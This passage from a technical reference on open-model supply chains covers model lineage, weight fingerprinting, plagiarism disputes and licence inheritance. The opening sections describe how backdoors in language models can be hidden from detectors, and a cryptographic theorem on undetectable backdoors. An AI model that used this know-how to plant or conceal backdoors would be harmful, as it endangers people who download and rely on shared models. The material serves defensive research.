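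An attacker can download a published detector and keep changing the backdoor until it passes. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test this case, but they suggest that an attacker could spread the change over more matrices and patterns, which might make the backdoor less successful. An attacker can evade Lelle's detector by choosing a trigger unlike any phrase in its set. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that extra training could make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger, so their scanner would lose the help it gets from near matches to the trigger.

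Hiding a backdoor can weaken it or damage the model, though. Hughes and colleagues trained models to keep their internal activity and output on clean inputs close to the original model's. Backdoors that made a model's tone negative still worked 68% of the time on average, excluding Llama-3.1-8B, which lost about half of its general ability in the training. Backdoors that removed refusals worked only 9% of the time, compared with 39% after ordinary training. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a comparable attack on their own detector and report that it could not avoid detection without weakening the backdoor. Both groups designed the attacks themselves, and someone with more time and a stronger motive might find a better one.

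### The undetectability theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that some models can contain backdoors that no efficient test can detect. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions that are widely accepted but unproven.

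"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first describes a backdoor that works for classifiers in general, but is hidden only from testers who can do no more than submit inputs and see the outputs. The attacker adds a part to the model that checks each input for a digital signature, which only the attacker has the secret key to produce. To find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, a tester would have to forge a signature. People who download a model from a hub also have its weights, so they might notice the added part.

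The second result holds even if the tester has the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer, whose weights the developer draws at random and never trains (a method called random Fourier features). An attacker can instead draw them from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. With the secret pattern, the attacker can change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

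Neither result shows that the backdoors people are likely to encounter on a hub are undetectable. Large language models have many layers, and training adjusts nearly all of their weights, so the second proof doesn't apply to them. A tester can also compare an adapter with its public base model. The theorem concerns backdoors constructed in a special way. Poisoning a training set with 25 examples is far easier but doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will be undetectable, and the detectors described here have found many backdoors made that way.

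## Lineage and model fingerprints

To compare an adapter with its base model, a tester has to know which model that is. The model card usually names one, but its publisher may have been careless or dishonest.

Lineage is the relation of descent between models. It forms a graph, with an arrow from each parent to each child. A model is another's child if the calculation that produced its weights started from some or all of the other's learned weights. An adapter also counts as a child of the base model it modifies. A fine-tune or quantized copy has one parent, while a merge has several, so branches that separate can join again:

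- Heron-Base is the parent of Heron-Med, Heron-Dutch and Letter-LoRA.
- Heron-Base, Heron-Med and Heron-Dutch are the parents of Heron-Merge.
- Heron-Merge and Letter-LoRA are the parents of Heron-GGUF.

### Hard cases

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. The student inherits the teacher's behaviour but not its weights, so the teacher isn't its parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, is a Qwen model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Its parent is the Qwen model, but it could still have picked up unwanted behaviour from R1.

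Training from scratch begins with random weights, which a program generates from a number called the seed. If two laboratories happen to use the same program, architecture and seed, they start from identical weights. The resulting models aren't relatives, because the weights they started from were untrained.

A developer can also enlarge a model, for instance by copying its feed-forward layers several times and training the copies to specialise. This is called upcycling. The larger model is a child of the smaller one, even though most of its weights may be in the copied layers and may have changed a lot since.

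A single transplanted layer is the hardest case. If 31 of a model's 32 layers come from one model and the last from another, it has two parents under the definition above. *SoK* (Shao, Li et al., 2025), a survey of methods for tracing models, uses a stricter definition, under which a derived model inherits a "substantial portion" of the source's learned parameters. One layer in 32 probably falls short of that. The stricter definition may be sensible for copyright, but someone looking for the source of a flaw also needs to know about the single layer. A useful record would therefore list which parts came from which parent.

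### Parents by declaration

Hugging Face relies on publishers to name a model's parents, which they can do in the base_model field of the model card. The field accepts several names, so a publisher can list every model in a merge. But Hugging Face doesn't compare the weights to check the entry. Nothing on Heron-GGUF's page would show that Letter-LoRA is missing from the field.

Most counts of derivatives rely on publishers' declarations of parent models, which don't reveal how many parents are undeclared. An empty field may mean that the publisher trained the model from scratch, forgot to name the parent, or wanted to hide it. To estimate how many parents are missing, somebody would have to take a random sample of models and identify their parents from the weights.

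*TensorGuard* (Wu, Zhao and Wang, 2025) notes that Meta requires models derived from Llama to include "Llama" in their names, but has had no technical means of checking whether publishers comply. The paper's tool measures how a model's gradients respond to small random disturbances. It assigned 94% of 58 models to the right family, which would be accurate enough to find suspicious entries in a hub's records, but not to correct them automatically.

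Experiments that test methods for tracing models also rely partly on declared lineage. Researchers typically collect fine-tunes and merges from Hugging Face and treat the stated base model as the correct answer. If the stated base is false and a method identifies the real one, the experiment counts that result as an error.

### Hashes, watermarks and fingerprints

File hashes don't help find related models. Suppose the hobbyist trains Heron-Base for one step, which changes one weight from 0.237 to 0.236 and others by similar amounts. The new model behaves almost exactly like the old one, but its SHA-256 digest is completely different. Comparing the digests shows that the files differ, but not by how much.

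A watermark is planted in a model by its owner before release. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) train a model to give unusual but sensible answers to chosen questions. For instance, when asked for the official language of Germany, it answers "Deutsch" instead of "German". The owner can later put the same questions to a suspect model, even through a web service. This is a harmless backdoor, with each question as a trigger.

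"Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models" reports training Llama-3.1-8B to give planted answers to 24,576 secret questions without much loss of ability. An owner needs many questions because anyone who sees one during a dispute can block it afterwards. Asking many questions also reduces false accusations. With the method's usual settings, an unrelated model should match any one planted answer at most a third of the time. If the owner asks 100 questions and accuses only models that match more than 60 answers, the chance of accusing an unrelated model is below one in a million by the paper's formula.

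Nasery and colleagues call these marks fingerprints. Shao and colleagues reserve that word for features a model already has, as does this reference. Watermarks can't help with the many models that are already public, because an owner can't add a mark to copies that other people have downloaded. A fingerprint needs no preparation, but it has to survive any changes the next publisher makes to the model.

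### A product that survives disguise

A dishonest publisher can change every number in an attention matrix without changing what the model does. In each attention part, the model multiplies a token's vector x by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and an earlier token's vector y by a matrix W_K to get a key. The product of the query and the key determines how much attention x pays to y:

score = (xW_Q)(yW_K)ᵀ = x(W_Q·W_Kᵀ)yᵀ

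The two matrices affect the score only through their product. The publisher can therefore choose any invertible matrix R, replace W_Q with W_Q·R, and replace W_K with W_K·(R⁻¹)ᵀ. The new product is

W_Q·R·R⁻¹·W_Kᵀ = W_Q·W_Kᵀ

With single numbers instead of matrices, 3 × 4 might become 6 × 2. Both factors have changed, but the product is still 12. Similarly, the W_Q matrices might show no resemblance when compared directly, even though the products are identical.

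Most current language models leave a dishonest publisher far less freedom than this. They use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position. If ρᵢ is the rotation at position i, the disguised score contains

W_Q·R·ρᵢ·ρⱼᵀ·R⁻¹·W_Kᵀ

The rotations now separate R from R⁻¹, so the two cancel only if R commutes with the rotations, which act on pairs of coordinates. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a disguise can turn each pair by its own angle, and can enlarge a pair in the query while shrinking it by the same factor in the key. That leaves 128 numbers to choose for an attention head with 128 coordinates, compared with 16,384 for an unrestricted R.

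Attention uses two further matrices, W_V and W_O, which determine what information passes from one token to another. Rotary encoding doesn't act between them, so a publisher can disguise them with any invertible R. Their product is unchanged for the same reason as the product of W_Q and W_Kᵀ.

### Reading descent from the weights

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, built a fingerprint called GhostSpec from these two products. It calculates the singular values of both products for each layer. Reordering a matrix's rows or columns doesn't change its singular values, so they also stay the same when someone shuffles a model's coordinates to disguise it. GhostSpec keeps the largest values because fine-tuning tends to change the small ones. It also matches up the layers of the two models so that it can compare models of different depths.

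GhostSpec made a single mistake on 55 pairs of models, for an F1 score (which accounts for both missed relatives and false matches) of 0.9867. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on those same pairs, so the method might do somewhat worse on new ones. Some unrelated models also scored as fairly similar. OPT-6.7B, for example, scored 0.50 against Llama-2-7B, while true descendants scored about 0.89 to 0.98.

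AWM, Zeng and colleagues' method, compares the matrices themselves, after first undoing any reordering of the model's coordinates. A publisher who reorders the coordinates has to do so everywhere, including in the embedding table, so AWM finds the order and signs that best align the vectors of tokens that both vocabularies share. It needs only about 100 shared tokens, so a vocabulary transplant that keeps their vectors shouldn't defeat it.

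AWM then compares the query and key matrices layer by layer with a measure called centered kernel alignment. This starts by multiplying each matrix X by its own transpose. If a disguise has replaced X with XU, where U is a rotation, the rotation disappears:

XU(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

The comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card. Zeng and colleagues tested it on 60 related pairs of models and 90 unrelated pairs, and it separated the two groups perfectly. The related pairs included models enlarged by upcycling, models with image or audio input, and Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 1.5%. Eight ordinary descendants of Llama-2-7B scored between 96.8% and 99.99%.

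The gap was much narrower for one heavily altered model. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by cutting down a model with 8 billion weights and training what was left. In the published statistics, its similarity to Llama-3-8B was about 4%, not far above the highest score for an unrelated pair. The 90 unrelated pairs came from only 20 models, so they aren't 90 independent tests. I would trust a score of 97% much more than the perfect record as a whole.

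These averages can also hide a transplanted layer. If one layer of 32 scored 100% and the others scored 0.5%, the average would be 3.6%. AWM might not find even that one match, because it reorders every layer according to the embeddings, which would come from the other parent. Someone looking for a transplant should compare the layers separately and look at the highest score.

#### Tracing a model to its random start

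*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fingerprints a model using traces of its random starting weights. Even before training, these weights make some output tokens more likely than others. Training changes these biases almost completely, leaving an average correlation of only about 0.006 with the original ones, but this correlation is still detectable over thousands of random inputs.

Tong and colleagues' test feeds random vectors to two models, finds the outputs that both score lowest, and checks whether the two models' scores for those outputs rise and fall together. It produces a p-value, the chance of seeing so much agreement if the models were unrelated. They declare a match when the p-value is below 0.01.

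SeedPrints was tested on small models trained from four seeds on the same text in the same order. It matched each trained model to its own starting weights and to none of the others. Further training on program code changed one model so much that four older methods no longer recognised it, but SeedPrints did. It also linked CodeLlama-7B to Llama-2-7B after 500 billion tokens of further training, with a p-value of 0.002.

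A threshold of 0.01 allows about one false match in 100 comparisons of unrelated models. That is acceptable when there is one suspected parent, but checking a model against 1,000 possible parents would produce about ten false matches. SeedPrints may also link models that share only a seed. If a publisher has shuffled the model's coordinates, the same random vector is no longer an equivalent input for both models, so the tester must first undo the shuffling, as AWM does.

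### When only the outputs are available

The practice in Utrecht has its model's weights on disk, but a laboratory that suspects a company of running the laboratory's model behind a web service can usually see only the service's answers.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, search for prompts on which a base model gives two words almost equal probability. Each prompt asks for a random word and ends with a string of tokens chosen to make, say, "river" slightly more likely than "table". An unrelated model would share that preference only by chance. Their method, LLMPrint, uses 300 such prompts and counts how many of the base model's preferences the suspect model shares. To set the threshold, it measures how often models known to be unrelated agree by chance.

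If the service returns only text, the tester sends each prompt 100 times and records which of the two words comes first more often, which takes 30,000 requests in total. Across five base models and nearly 700 fine-tuned or quantized models, LLMPrint found 81% to 98% of the true descendants this way and wrongly matched at most 1.5% of the others. The descendants it missed tended to have lost much of their general ability.

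The prompts have to stay secret. An attacker who knew them and the word pairs could train a small adapter to reverse the preferences and escape detection completely. Attackers who knew only how the method works almost always failed. An owner who reveals the prompts to prove one case may therefore need a new set for the next, and producing a set for Llama-3-8B takes about 60 hours on a single graphics card.

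#### Private adapters

Many services run a public base model with a private adapter, and a match with the base reveals nothing about the adapter. In *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) send the same inputs to the service and to their own copy of the base model, then study the differences between the outputs. In a test on five services, they could tell whether two sets of outputs came from the same adapter or from separately trained adapters of the same kind, with an AUC of 0.940. At a setting that found 95% of true matches, the method also wrongly matched 10% of the other pairs.

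The method works only if the tester knows the exact base model and the service returns detailed scores. When a service returned only its final label, the results were close to chance. Five services are also too few to predict how well the method would work on others. It seems better suited to a company checking its own systems than to an outsider investigating a competitor.

Adapters on a hub are easier to compare because the tester can download them. Comparing the matrices B and A separately can miss a copy, because replacing them with BR and R⁻¹A, for any invertible R, leaves their product unchanged. Somebody could disguise a copy of Letter-LoRA this way, but multiplying its matrices would still give the same BA.

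The same idea could expose the gap in Heron-GGUF's record. Subtracting Heron-Merge's weights from Heron-GGUF's would leave Letter-LoRA's contribution plus rounding errors. A tester with a copy of Letter-LoRA could then check whether it accounts for the difference.

### A common benchmark

Researchers who test only their own method can choose models that suit it. Shao and colleagues therefore compared eight methods on one collection, LeaFBench, which contains 149 versions of seven widely used models. The third column shows how many true descendants each method found when it was allowed to wrongly match 1% of unrelated pairs:

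| Method | What it examines | Descendants found | AUC, all models | AUC, merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Spread of the attention weights | 99.2% | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 94.3% | 0.994 | 0.985 |
| REEF | Internal activity | 63.4% | 0.896 | 0.936 |
| Gradient | Response to disturbances | 37.4% | 0.798 | 0.818 |
| TRAP | Answers to specially built prompts | 22.7% | 0.712 | 0.670 |
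| MET | Statistics of the answers | 35.6% | 0.654 | 0.568 |
| LLMmap | Answers to chosen questions | 25.3% | 0.632 | 0.579 |
| SEF | Average meaning of the answers | 28.2% | 0.581 | 0.578 |

The methods that read the weights did far better than those that used only the models' answers. Shao and colleagues judge the answer-only methods too unreliable for practical use. LLMPrint wasn't among the eight methods, and its better results come from its developers' own tests, in which TRAP wrongly matched at least half of the unrelated models. SeedPrints reached an AUC of 0.992 on 58 of the benchmark's models, about the same as PDF.

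Even the best scores depend on how the models were modified. On the 150 pairs that Zeng and colleagues chose, which involved more pruning and much longer further training, PDF found only 75% of descendants at the same rate of false matches, and 40% of the pruned ones.

LeaFBench also includes distilled models, and PDF and HuRef both identified them perfectly. These students probably began as copies of the benchmark's base models, so the methods matched the weights the students had started with. Distillation does not itself copy the teacher's weights, so neither method would connect a student to its teacher if the developer had started the student from new random weights.

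### Merged models

The high scores for merges are less informative than they look, because the models in a merge share a base and nearly everything in the merged weights comes from it. Heron-Merge should match Heron-Base whether or not the hobbyist used Heron-Med.

A tester who suspects that a merge contains a particular fine-tune can subtract the base model before comparing them. For Heron-Merge, this leaves half of Heron-Med's task vector plus half of Heron-Dutch's. Zhang and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are nearly at right angles. If these two are at right angles and equally long, the remainder has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. In an equal merge of ten models, the similarity would be 0.32, still well above what an unrelated fine-tune would give.

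This calculation can confirm or exclude a suspected source model only if the tester has that model's weights. If the hobbyist had merged in a model that nobody else had seen, the tester would find something unexplained in the remainder but couldn't identify its source.

### Deliberate removal

Zeng and colleagues applied shuffling, sign changes, rescaling and rotation to five models, and AWM gave a similarity of 100% every time. These transformations don't change the model's behaviour, and AWM can provably undo them. An attacker who accepts some change in behaviour has more options.

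Wang and colleagues tested one such attack on their own method. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on a task while rewarding it for moving its singular values away from the original model's, and found it difficult to change them much without making the model worse. This is encouraging, but they tested only one small model and one kind of attack, which they designed themselves.

Fingerprinting methods that use only a model's answers are easier to evade. The survey by Shao and colleagues describes attacks that pass every answer through a second language model, which rewords it and removes the first model's characteristic patterns, but slows down the service. Shao and colleagues think that no published attack yet combines speed with high effectiveness, and that research on removing fingerprints from weights has barely begun.

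The surest way to evade a weight fingerprint is to train a new model from random weights on the old model's answers. This costs far more than the other methods, and the new model is not a descendant under the definition used here.

### False claims of parenthood

A high similarity score does not show which model descends from the other. Heron-Med was made from Heron-Base, but the score would be the same if the laboratory had made Heron-Base from Heron-Med. Two models made from the same parent also resemble each other, though neither descends from the other. A publisher could exploit this ambiguity by claiming that a popular model descends from theirs.

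Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, designed a method that also tries to reject such claims. It needs three sets of weights: the alleged parent's (θ_P), the child's (θ_C), and the random weights from which the parent's own training began (θ₀). It constructs a third model that should contain whatever the child lost or changed:

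θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

If a weight was 0.05 at the random start, 0.50 in the parent and 0.70 in the child, it becomes −0.15 in the third model. The method runs all three models on test inputs and turns their responses into vectors. If the claimed lineage is true, the parent's vector should roughly equal the sum of the other two.

Shang and colleagues report that the method works for image classifiers, image generators and language models. Their theorem establishes only a necessary condition, so failing the test rules out a parent-child relationship but passing doesn't prove one. The method also needs the parent's random starting weights, which few publishers release. It is meant for a trusted authority that can require both sides to hand over evidence, and a hub user could rarely apply it.

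### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In 2024 a student group at Stanford University released Llama3-V, a model that could read images, as its own work. Users noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The students first replied that they had used only MiniCPM's tokenizer.

The weights of the language part could not show whether the students had copied MiniCPM, because both models were built on Meta's Llama 3 and would have resembled each other anyway. The stronger evidence was that Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo slips and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. MiniCPM's developers had scanned and labelled those slips themselves and had not published the data.

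Two of the students then apologised and withdrew the model, saying that the third had written the code. Their apology largely settled whether the model had been copied, but the shared mistakes were strong evidence on their own, because two teams are unlikely to make the same errors on data that only one of them has.

### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The analysis compared how the spread of the attention weights varies from layer to layer in the two models, the method listed as PDF in the benchmark. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation, saying that it had developed and trained the model itself rather than further training another company's model, and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

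Wang and colleagues later got a similar result with GhostSpec. They found that Pangu resembled Qwen2.5-14B and a mathematics model made from it, but had almost nothing in common with models such as Llama-2-13B. They called this a potential connection and wrote that "further evidence is needed".

Their caution is justified because PDF reduces each matrix to a single number, so unrelated models can look alike more easily than with AWM. In one of Tong and colleagues' tests, PDF gave a similarity of 0.95 for two small models that started from different random weights, perhaps because they were trained on similar text. At a 1% false-match rate, PDF also missed two of the ten enlarged models in Zeng and colleagues' collection, so a low score would not have cleared Huawei either.

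The published evidence makes it plausible that Pangu reuses some of Qwen's weights, but doesn't prove it. Huawei could answer the question better than anyone by letting an independent examiner see copies of Pangu saved early in its training. These copies should trace back to random weights if Huawei trained the model from scratch, whereas if it started from Qwen, the earliest ones should resemble Qwen even more than the finished model does.

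### Finding the models to recheck

Proving that Heron-Med descends from Heron-Base does not show whether Heron-Med is safe. A useful fingerprint must survive fine-tuning, so it is insensitive to the kind of change that can add a backdoor. PoisonGPT was GPT-J-6B with a small edit that made it give false information about the moon landing, and a good weight fingerprint would still correctly identify it as a descendant of GPT-J-6B.

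Lineage becomes useful for safety once someone finds a flaw. Suppose the university group discovers that a stranger planted examples in Heron-Med's training data. The arrows lead from Heron-Med to Heron-Merge and then to Heron-GGUF, so the practice in Utrecht should test its model again. If the flaw were in Letter-LoRA, the declared record would not lead to Heron-GGUF, because the conversion account left the adapter out.

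Each listed descendant of a flawed model needs its own test, since merging or quantization may have weakened or changed the flaw. The list will also be incomplete, because chat templates and tokenizers are copied between repositories separately from the weights, and a student model can learn a teacher's faults from its outputs without inheriting its weights.

A hub could use fingerprints to find descendants that publishers haven't declared. Comparing all 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face with one base model, at 30 seconds each, would take a single graphics card about three years, or 100 cards about 11 days, not counting the time to read the files. The actual time would be lower, because AWM works only on language models and many repositories contain something else. Hugging Face could also compare each new model with the most popular bases at upload, and ask the publisher about any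 strong undeclared match. The publisher may have forgotten to declare the base, but the answer matters because the base's licence can impose duties on everything made from it.

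## Licences that pass from component to product

When a publisher leaves a parent off a model card, users may also miss the conditions in that parent's licence. A licence is an owner's permission for others to copy, change and share a work on stated conditions. Without one, copyright reserves those rights to the owner, so people can't assume they may use a model just because they can download it. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which 65.0% of models and 74.7% of datasets on Hugging Face had no recognisable licence tag.

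Licences differ mainly in what they require of someone who publishes a derivative. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, sorted about 605,000 models that had a licence entry in April 2025, which gives the shares in the last column:

| Kind | Examples | Conditions for publishing a derivative | Share of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0 | Pass on the licence text and existing notices | 62.8% |
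| Use-restricted and company licences | OpenRAIL, Llama Community License | Pass on the list of banned uses or the company's own terms | 19.0% |
| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC | Credit the maker and keep to non-commercial use | 3.1% |
| Share-alike and copyleft | CC BY-SA, GPL | Use the same or compatible terms for the derivative | 1.2% |

Another 13.5% had an unclear licence entry such as "other", and 0.4% were in the public domain. A few of the non-commercial licences also forbid publishing derivatives.

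OpenRAIL licences allow commercial use of a model but ban particular uses, such as surveillance. Anyone who passes the model on has to pass on the bans too. A company that writes its own licence can set whatever terms it wants, and may change them for the next version of the model. Google's licence for earlier Gemma models, quoted by Laufer and colleagues, required publishers to give every recipient a copy of the agreement, but Gemma 4 31B has the Apache 2.0 licence, according to *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026).

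### The Llama licence

Under Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, anyone who uses a Llama model or its outputs to create or improve another AI model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with "Llama". If Heron-Base were a Llama model, a merge built from it could be distributed as Llama-Heron-Merge but not as Heron-Llama-Merge.

Anyone who distributes copies must also include a text file called "Notice" with the sentence "Llama 4 is licensed under the Llama 4 Community License", followed by Meta's copyright line. The Llama 3.2 licence has the same naming and notice terms.

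The naming rule therefore also covers distilled models that contain none of Llama's weights. The Llama 3 licence banned using Llama to improve other language models. Meta dropped that ban in version 3.1, as *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) points out.

Other conditions concern use. SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* explains that derivatives of Llama 2 keep Meta's acceptable use policy and its requirement that companies with more than 700 million monthly users get separate permission. Publishers can add their own conditions, but they can't remove Meta's by choosing a different licence label. For example, one licence file on Hugging Face, *Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike 4.0 International Public License*, also names the Llama 2 licence in its heading.

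### A merge with conflicting licences

Suppose the laboratory publishes Heron-Base and the hobbyist publishes Heron-Dutch, both under Apache 2.0, while the university group publishes Heron-Med under CC BY-NC 4.0, which forbids commercial use. Letter-LoRA's author trained the adapter on sample letters licensed under CC BY-SA 4.0, a share-alike licence, and labels it Apache 2.0. The hobbyist puts the same label on Heron-Merge, as does the conversion account on Heron-GGUF. Assume for now that copyright protects weights and that anything made from a protected work inherits that work's licence conditions.

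The Apache parts cause no difficulty, because their licence lets people publish modified versions on other terms if they pass on the licence text and notices. Heron-Med's licence lets the hobbyist share a merge only for non-commercial purposes, with credit and a notice of the licence. By labelling the merge Apache, the hobbyist also offers strangers commercial use, a right that the university group kept and the hobbyist can't grant.

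The letters are licensed under CC BY-SA, which allows commercial use and forbids adding restrictions. If Heron-GGUF is an adaptation of them, its publisher must allow commercial use, but Heron-Med's licence forbids it. No label would then satisfy both the university group and the letters' owner. Changing it to CC BY-NC would satisfy only the group, and changing it to CC BY-SA would satisfy only the owner.

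| Party | Action | In breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and university group | Published their own models | No |
| Hobbyist | Offered Heron-Merge for commercial use without Heron-Med's conditions | Yes |
| Letter-LoRA's author | Put an Apache label on an adapter made from share-alike letters | Yes, if the adapter is an adaptation of the letters |
| Conversion account | Distributed the combination under Apache 2.0 | Yes, even if it trusted the labels |
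| Practice in Utrecht | Copied the model to its computer for paid work | Probably, though its good faith may limit what it owes |

Jewitt and colleagues argue that a developer can't remove a non-commercial restriction from a model and so has to choose a different one. The practice could also ask the university group for permission, since an owner can grant a commercial licence to anyone, but it would still have to deal with the letters.

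The practice could discover part of this in a few minutes. Heron-GGUF's card names Heron-Merge, and Heron-Merge's page leads to Heron-Med and its non-commercial licence if the hobbyist declared the parents. No page leads to the undeclared Letter-LoRA, and although a weight fingerprint might reveal the adapter, it would not reveal the letters the adapter was trained on. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face declared any training dataset.

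Using mislabelled material can be expensive. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence label, which gave nobody any rights to the books. A US court later held, in Bartz v. Anthropic, that training on books was fair use but acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Jewitt and colleagues report that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which the court approved in July 2026.

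### Measuring lost conditions

Four studies have compared licence labels along the path from dataset to application. Each measured something different:

| Study | Measure | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues, 2025 | Child's licence differs from its parent's | 320,065 pairs of models | 15.0% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | Application's licence conflicts with the model's | 362,424 links between models and applications | 35.5% |
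| Jewitt and colleagues, February 2026 | Permissively labelled model includes the full licence text and a copyright notice | 4,077 models | 3.2% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, July 2026 | Share-alike label on a dataset survives to the application | 15,678 chains | 4.7% |

A child model with a different licence from its parent is not necessarily in breach, since somebody who fine-tunes an Apache model may publish the result under a stricter licence. The direction of the changes is more worrying. Laufer and colleagues found that 84% of licence changes moved from earlier to later in a single ordering of licences, with most of the Gemma, Llama and OpenRAIL licences near the beginning. Children of CC BY-NC models were often labelled with the MIT licence, which allows the commercial use that the parent's licence forbids. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs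 their fear of enforcement.

Most of the conflicts behind the 35.5% rate in the 2025 audit, 109,214 of 128,568, involved a model with a use-restricted or company licence in an application with a permissive one. If these weren't counted as conflicts, the rate would be 5.3%. Jewitt and colleagues count them because such licences generally require applications to include the model's terms. But many programs on GitHub contain only code and a model's name, and the user's computer downloads the weights from the hub, which displays the licence. A developer who puts an MIT licence on that code hasn't necessarily offered the model under MIT terms.

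Under the compatibility rules behind the European Commission's Licensing Assistant, the rate for the same links was only 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues consider this too low because those rules don't cover the newer AI licences. The real rate of breach probably lies between the two figures, and finding it would require checking what each application distributes. Choosing another licence for the application could fix 86.4% of the conflicts, according to their software.

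#### Permissive labels without the licence text

MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who redistributes a work to include the licence text and preserve copyright notices. In the February 2026 audit, only 171 of 4,077 models with a permissive label came with the full text, and 132 of those also had a copyright notice. Only 7 of 462 repositories from large organisations had both, compared with 74.2% of GitHub applications. Jewitt and colleagues think the platforms' designs explain much of the difference. GitHub users expect a separate licence file, whereas Hugging Face treats the licence mainly as an entry on the model card.

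They argue that without these files, reuse may fall outside the licence and leave users with no permission. This seems too pessimistic when the owner chose the label, because marking a model "Apache 2.0" makes the owner's intention fairly clear, and a user can add the standard text before passing the model on. The files matter more as evidence of who the owner is, since a label applied by someone without rights to the model grants no permission.

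The audit also found that others often didn't keep the files even when a model included them. Only 121 of 2,104 applications preserved the notice from a model that had complete documentation. Courts do enforce such conditions. In 2024 a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for violating the GPL, a copyleft software licence.

#### Chains from dataset to application

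The July 2026 study followed 232,270 chains, each made up of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no clear licence. Of the rest, 37.5% lost at least one kind of licence along the way. Permissive labels survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, but every other kind that imposes conditions did so less than 7% of the time.

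These are shares of chains, and a popular model belongs to thousands of them. The small text model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache label and 21 declared training datasets, nine with no declared licence and three with share-alike licences. Jewitt and colleagues found it in 1,656 applications, which makes 34,776 chains across the 21 datasets, so this one model could account for as much as 15% of the sample. They also count "other" as no clear licence, although some publishers may use that entry for valid terms of their own.

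### Whether copyright protects weights

The university group can enforce Heron-Med's conditions through copyright only if copyright protects its weights, which is unsettled. The main objection is that no person wrote them, since an algorithm set each number to reduce the model's errors. In March 2025 a US appeals court confirmed in Thaler v. Perlmutter that copyright requires a human author. That case concerned a picture made by an AI system, but the same reasoning could apply to weights.

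One argument for copyright in model weights is that people choose the data, the architecture and the training method, and those choices shape the result. A compiler also produces numbers that no programmer typed, yet copyright protects compiled software. The comparison is limited because a compiler translates a program that somebody wrote, while training data usually comes from thousands of other authors. Weights could also qualify for the EU's database right, which protects investment rather than creativity, though it isn't clear that they are a database in the legal sense.

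The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe free and open-source licensing of a model as licensing that "makes use of copyright". This implies that copyright protects something in a model, but the guidelines don't specify what. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines aren't legally binding and apply only to the AI Act, so they don't settle the question.

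If copyright doesn't protect weights, a licence could still bind people as a contract. Creative Commons provides for this, and under the licence file on Hugging Face, using the work counts as accepting its terms. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. The practice in Utrecht got its file from the conversion account and may never have seen Heron-Med's licence, so the university group would struggle to show that the practice had agreed to it.

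#### Copies of the training data

The letters' owner, by contrast, has to show that Letter-LoRA contains the letters or that training on them required permission. In the EU, people may generally copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. If this exception covers the training, Letter-LoRA's author didn't need the share-alike licence and isn't bound by it. US courts decide fair use case by case. In 2025 one court rejected the defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal material to build a competing product, while another accepted it from Meta on the evidence before it.

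Courts have also disagreed about whether weights contain copies. In November 2025 the High Court in London held in Getty Images v. Stability AI that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy, because they didn't store the photographs. A week later the Munich Regional Court held in GEMA v. OpenAI that a model's weights contained copies of song lyrics the model could reproduce. Both are first-instance rulings, which higher courts need not follow.

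The facts explain some of the difference, since the model in the Munich case repeated lyrics almost word for word. In the US Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training, the answer likewise depends on whether a model has retained substantial protected expression. On that view, an adapter that has learned only how formal letters usually begin and end isn't a copy of any letter, but one that reproduces whole paragraphs might be.

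### Adapters and merges as derivative works

Even if copyright protects a base model, an adapter published as a separate file contains none of the base model's weights. The adapter's author can argue that the matrices B and A are new numbers, and that only the user makes a derivative, by combining them with the base. The base model's owner can reply that those numbers were calculated from the base during training, and that the adapter is useless without it.

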